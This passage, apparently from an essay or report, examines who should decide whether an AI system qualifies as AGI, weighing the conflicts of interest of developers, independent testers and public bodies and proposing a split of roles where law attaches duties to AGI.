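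A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies success, who can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rules. Benefiting from a verdict isn't counted as proof of bias. For OpenAI's charter, the audit notes that the company could gain from announcing AGI, because that helps it raise money, and also from denying that it has AGI, because that may spare it regulation. Nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets the charter's definition.

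Aguilera Briones has an interest too, and acknowledges that wide use of the procedure would help their career. They respond that the procedure never declares any system to be AGI, and that openness is a more realistic standard than neutrality. The point about openness is convincing. The other is weaker, because people who use the ratings to choose between definitions will often also be choosing between verdicts on whether a system is AGI.

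Aguilera Briones designed the criteria to settle whether a system is AGI, but accepts that someone who wants an early warning of danger should tolerate more false positives.

### Developers, independent testers and public bodies

Developers know the most about their own systems, because they have access to unreleased models and training data and know how to get the best performance out of a model. OpenAI had a point when it complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. But a developer that both sets a threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it is grading itself. Aguilera Briones finds this arrangement in developers' rules for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, its leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal group. Anthropic also decides internally, though it publishes risk reports and a record of changes, and says it aims for independent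 review.

Independent testers have less reason to want a particular verdict. ARC Prize, for instance, passed up the chance to announce that its own benchmark had detected AGI. Its independence is limited, though, because it designs and revises the tasks and has an interest in people using them. A bigger problem is that developers can choose who gets access. Marcus complains that enthusiasts got an early look at Astra and sceptics did not. If three of ten experts would honestly call a system AGI, and the developer invites only those three, the verdict will be unanimous.

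A regulator, court or official standards body can publish its reasons, hear appeals and answer to the people its decision affects. But it may lack technical staff, or favour a company that its government wants to succeed. Aguilera Briones warns that handing the definition to a national ministry can replace one judge who has a stake in the outcome with another.

Most countries can't build their own tests at the scale of the leading laboratories. The nineteen Latin American countries in one regional index, for example, produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. Countries like these can still employ a few specialists to examine an imported definition, document where it fails locally and advise against adopting a revision, which costs far less than training a large model.

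The right judge depends on what follows from the verdict. For a bet between two people, a panel that both accept is enough. A contract also needs a way to start the process when one side would rather wait. Where a law attaches duties to AGI, it makes sense to divide the work:

- The developer provides the system, recommends a harness and has to disclose what it knows about contamination.
- Several independent groups, chosen without the developer's approval, run the tests and publish all the results.
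- A public body decides whether the results meet the legal threshold, gives its reasons and hears appeals, including from people outside the industry.

The public body should also be free to find that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise, it would have to count a task that nobody has run as either a pass or a failure.
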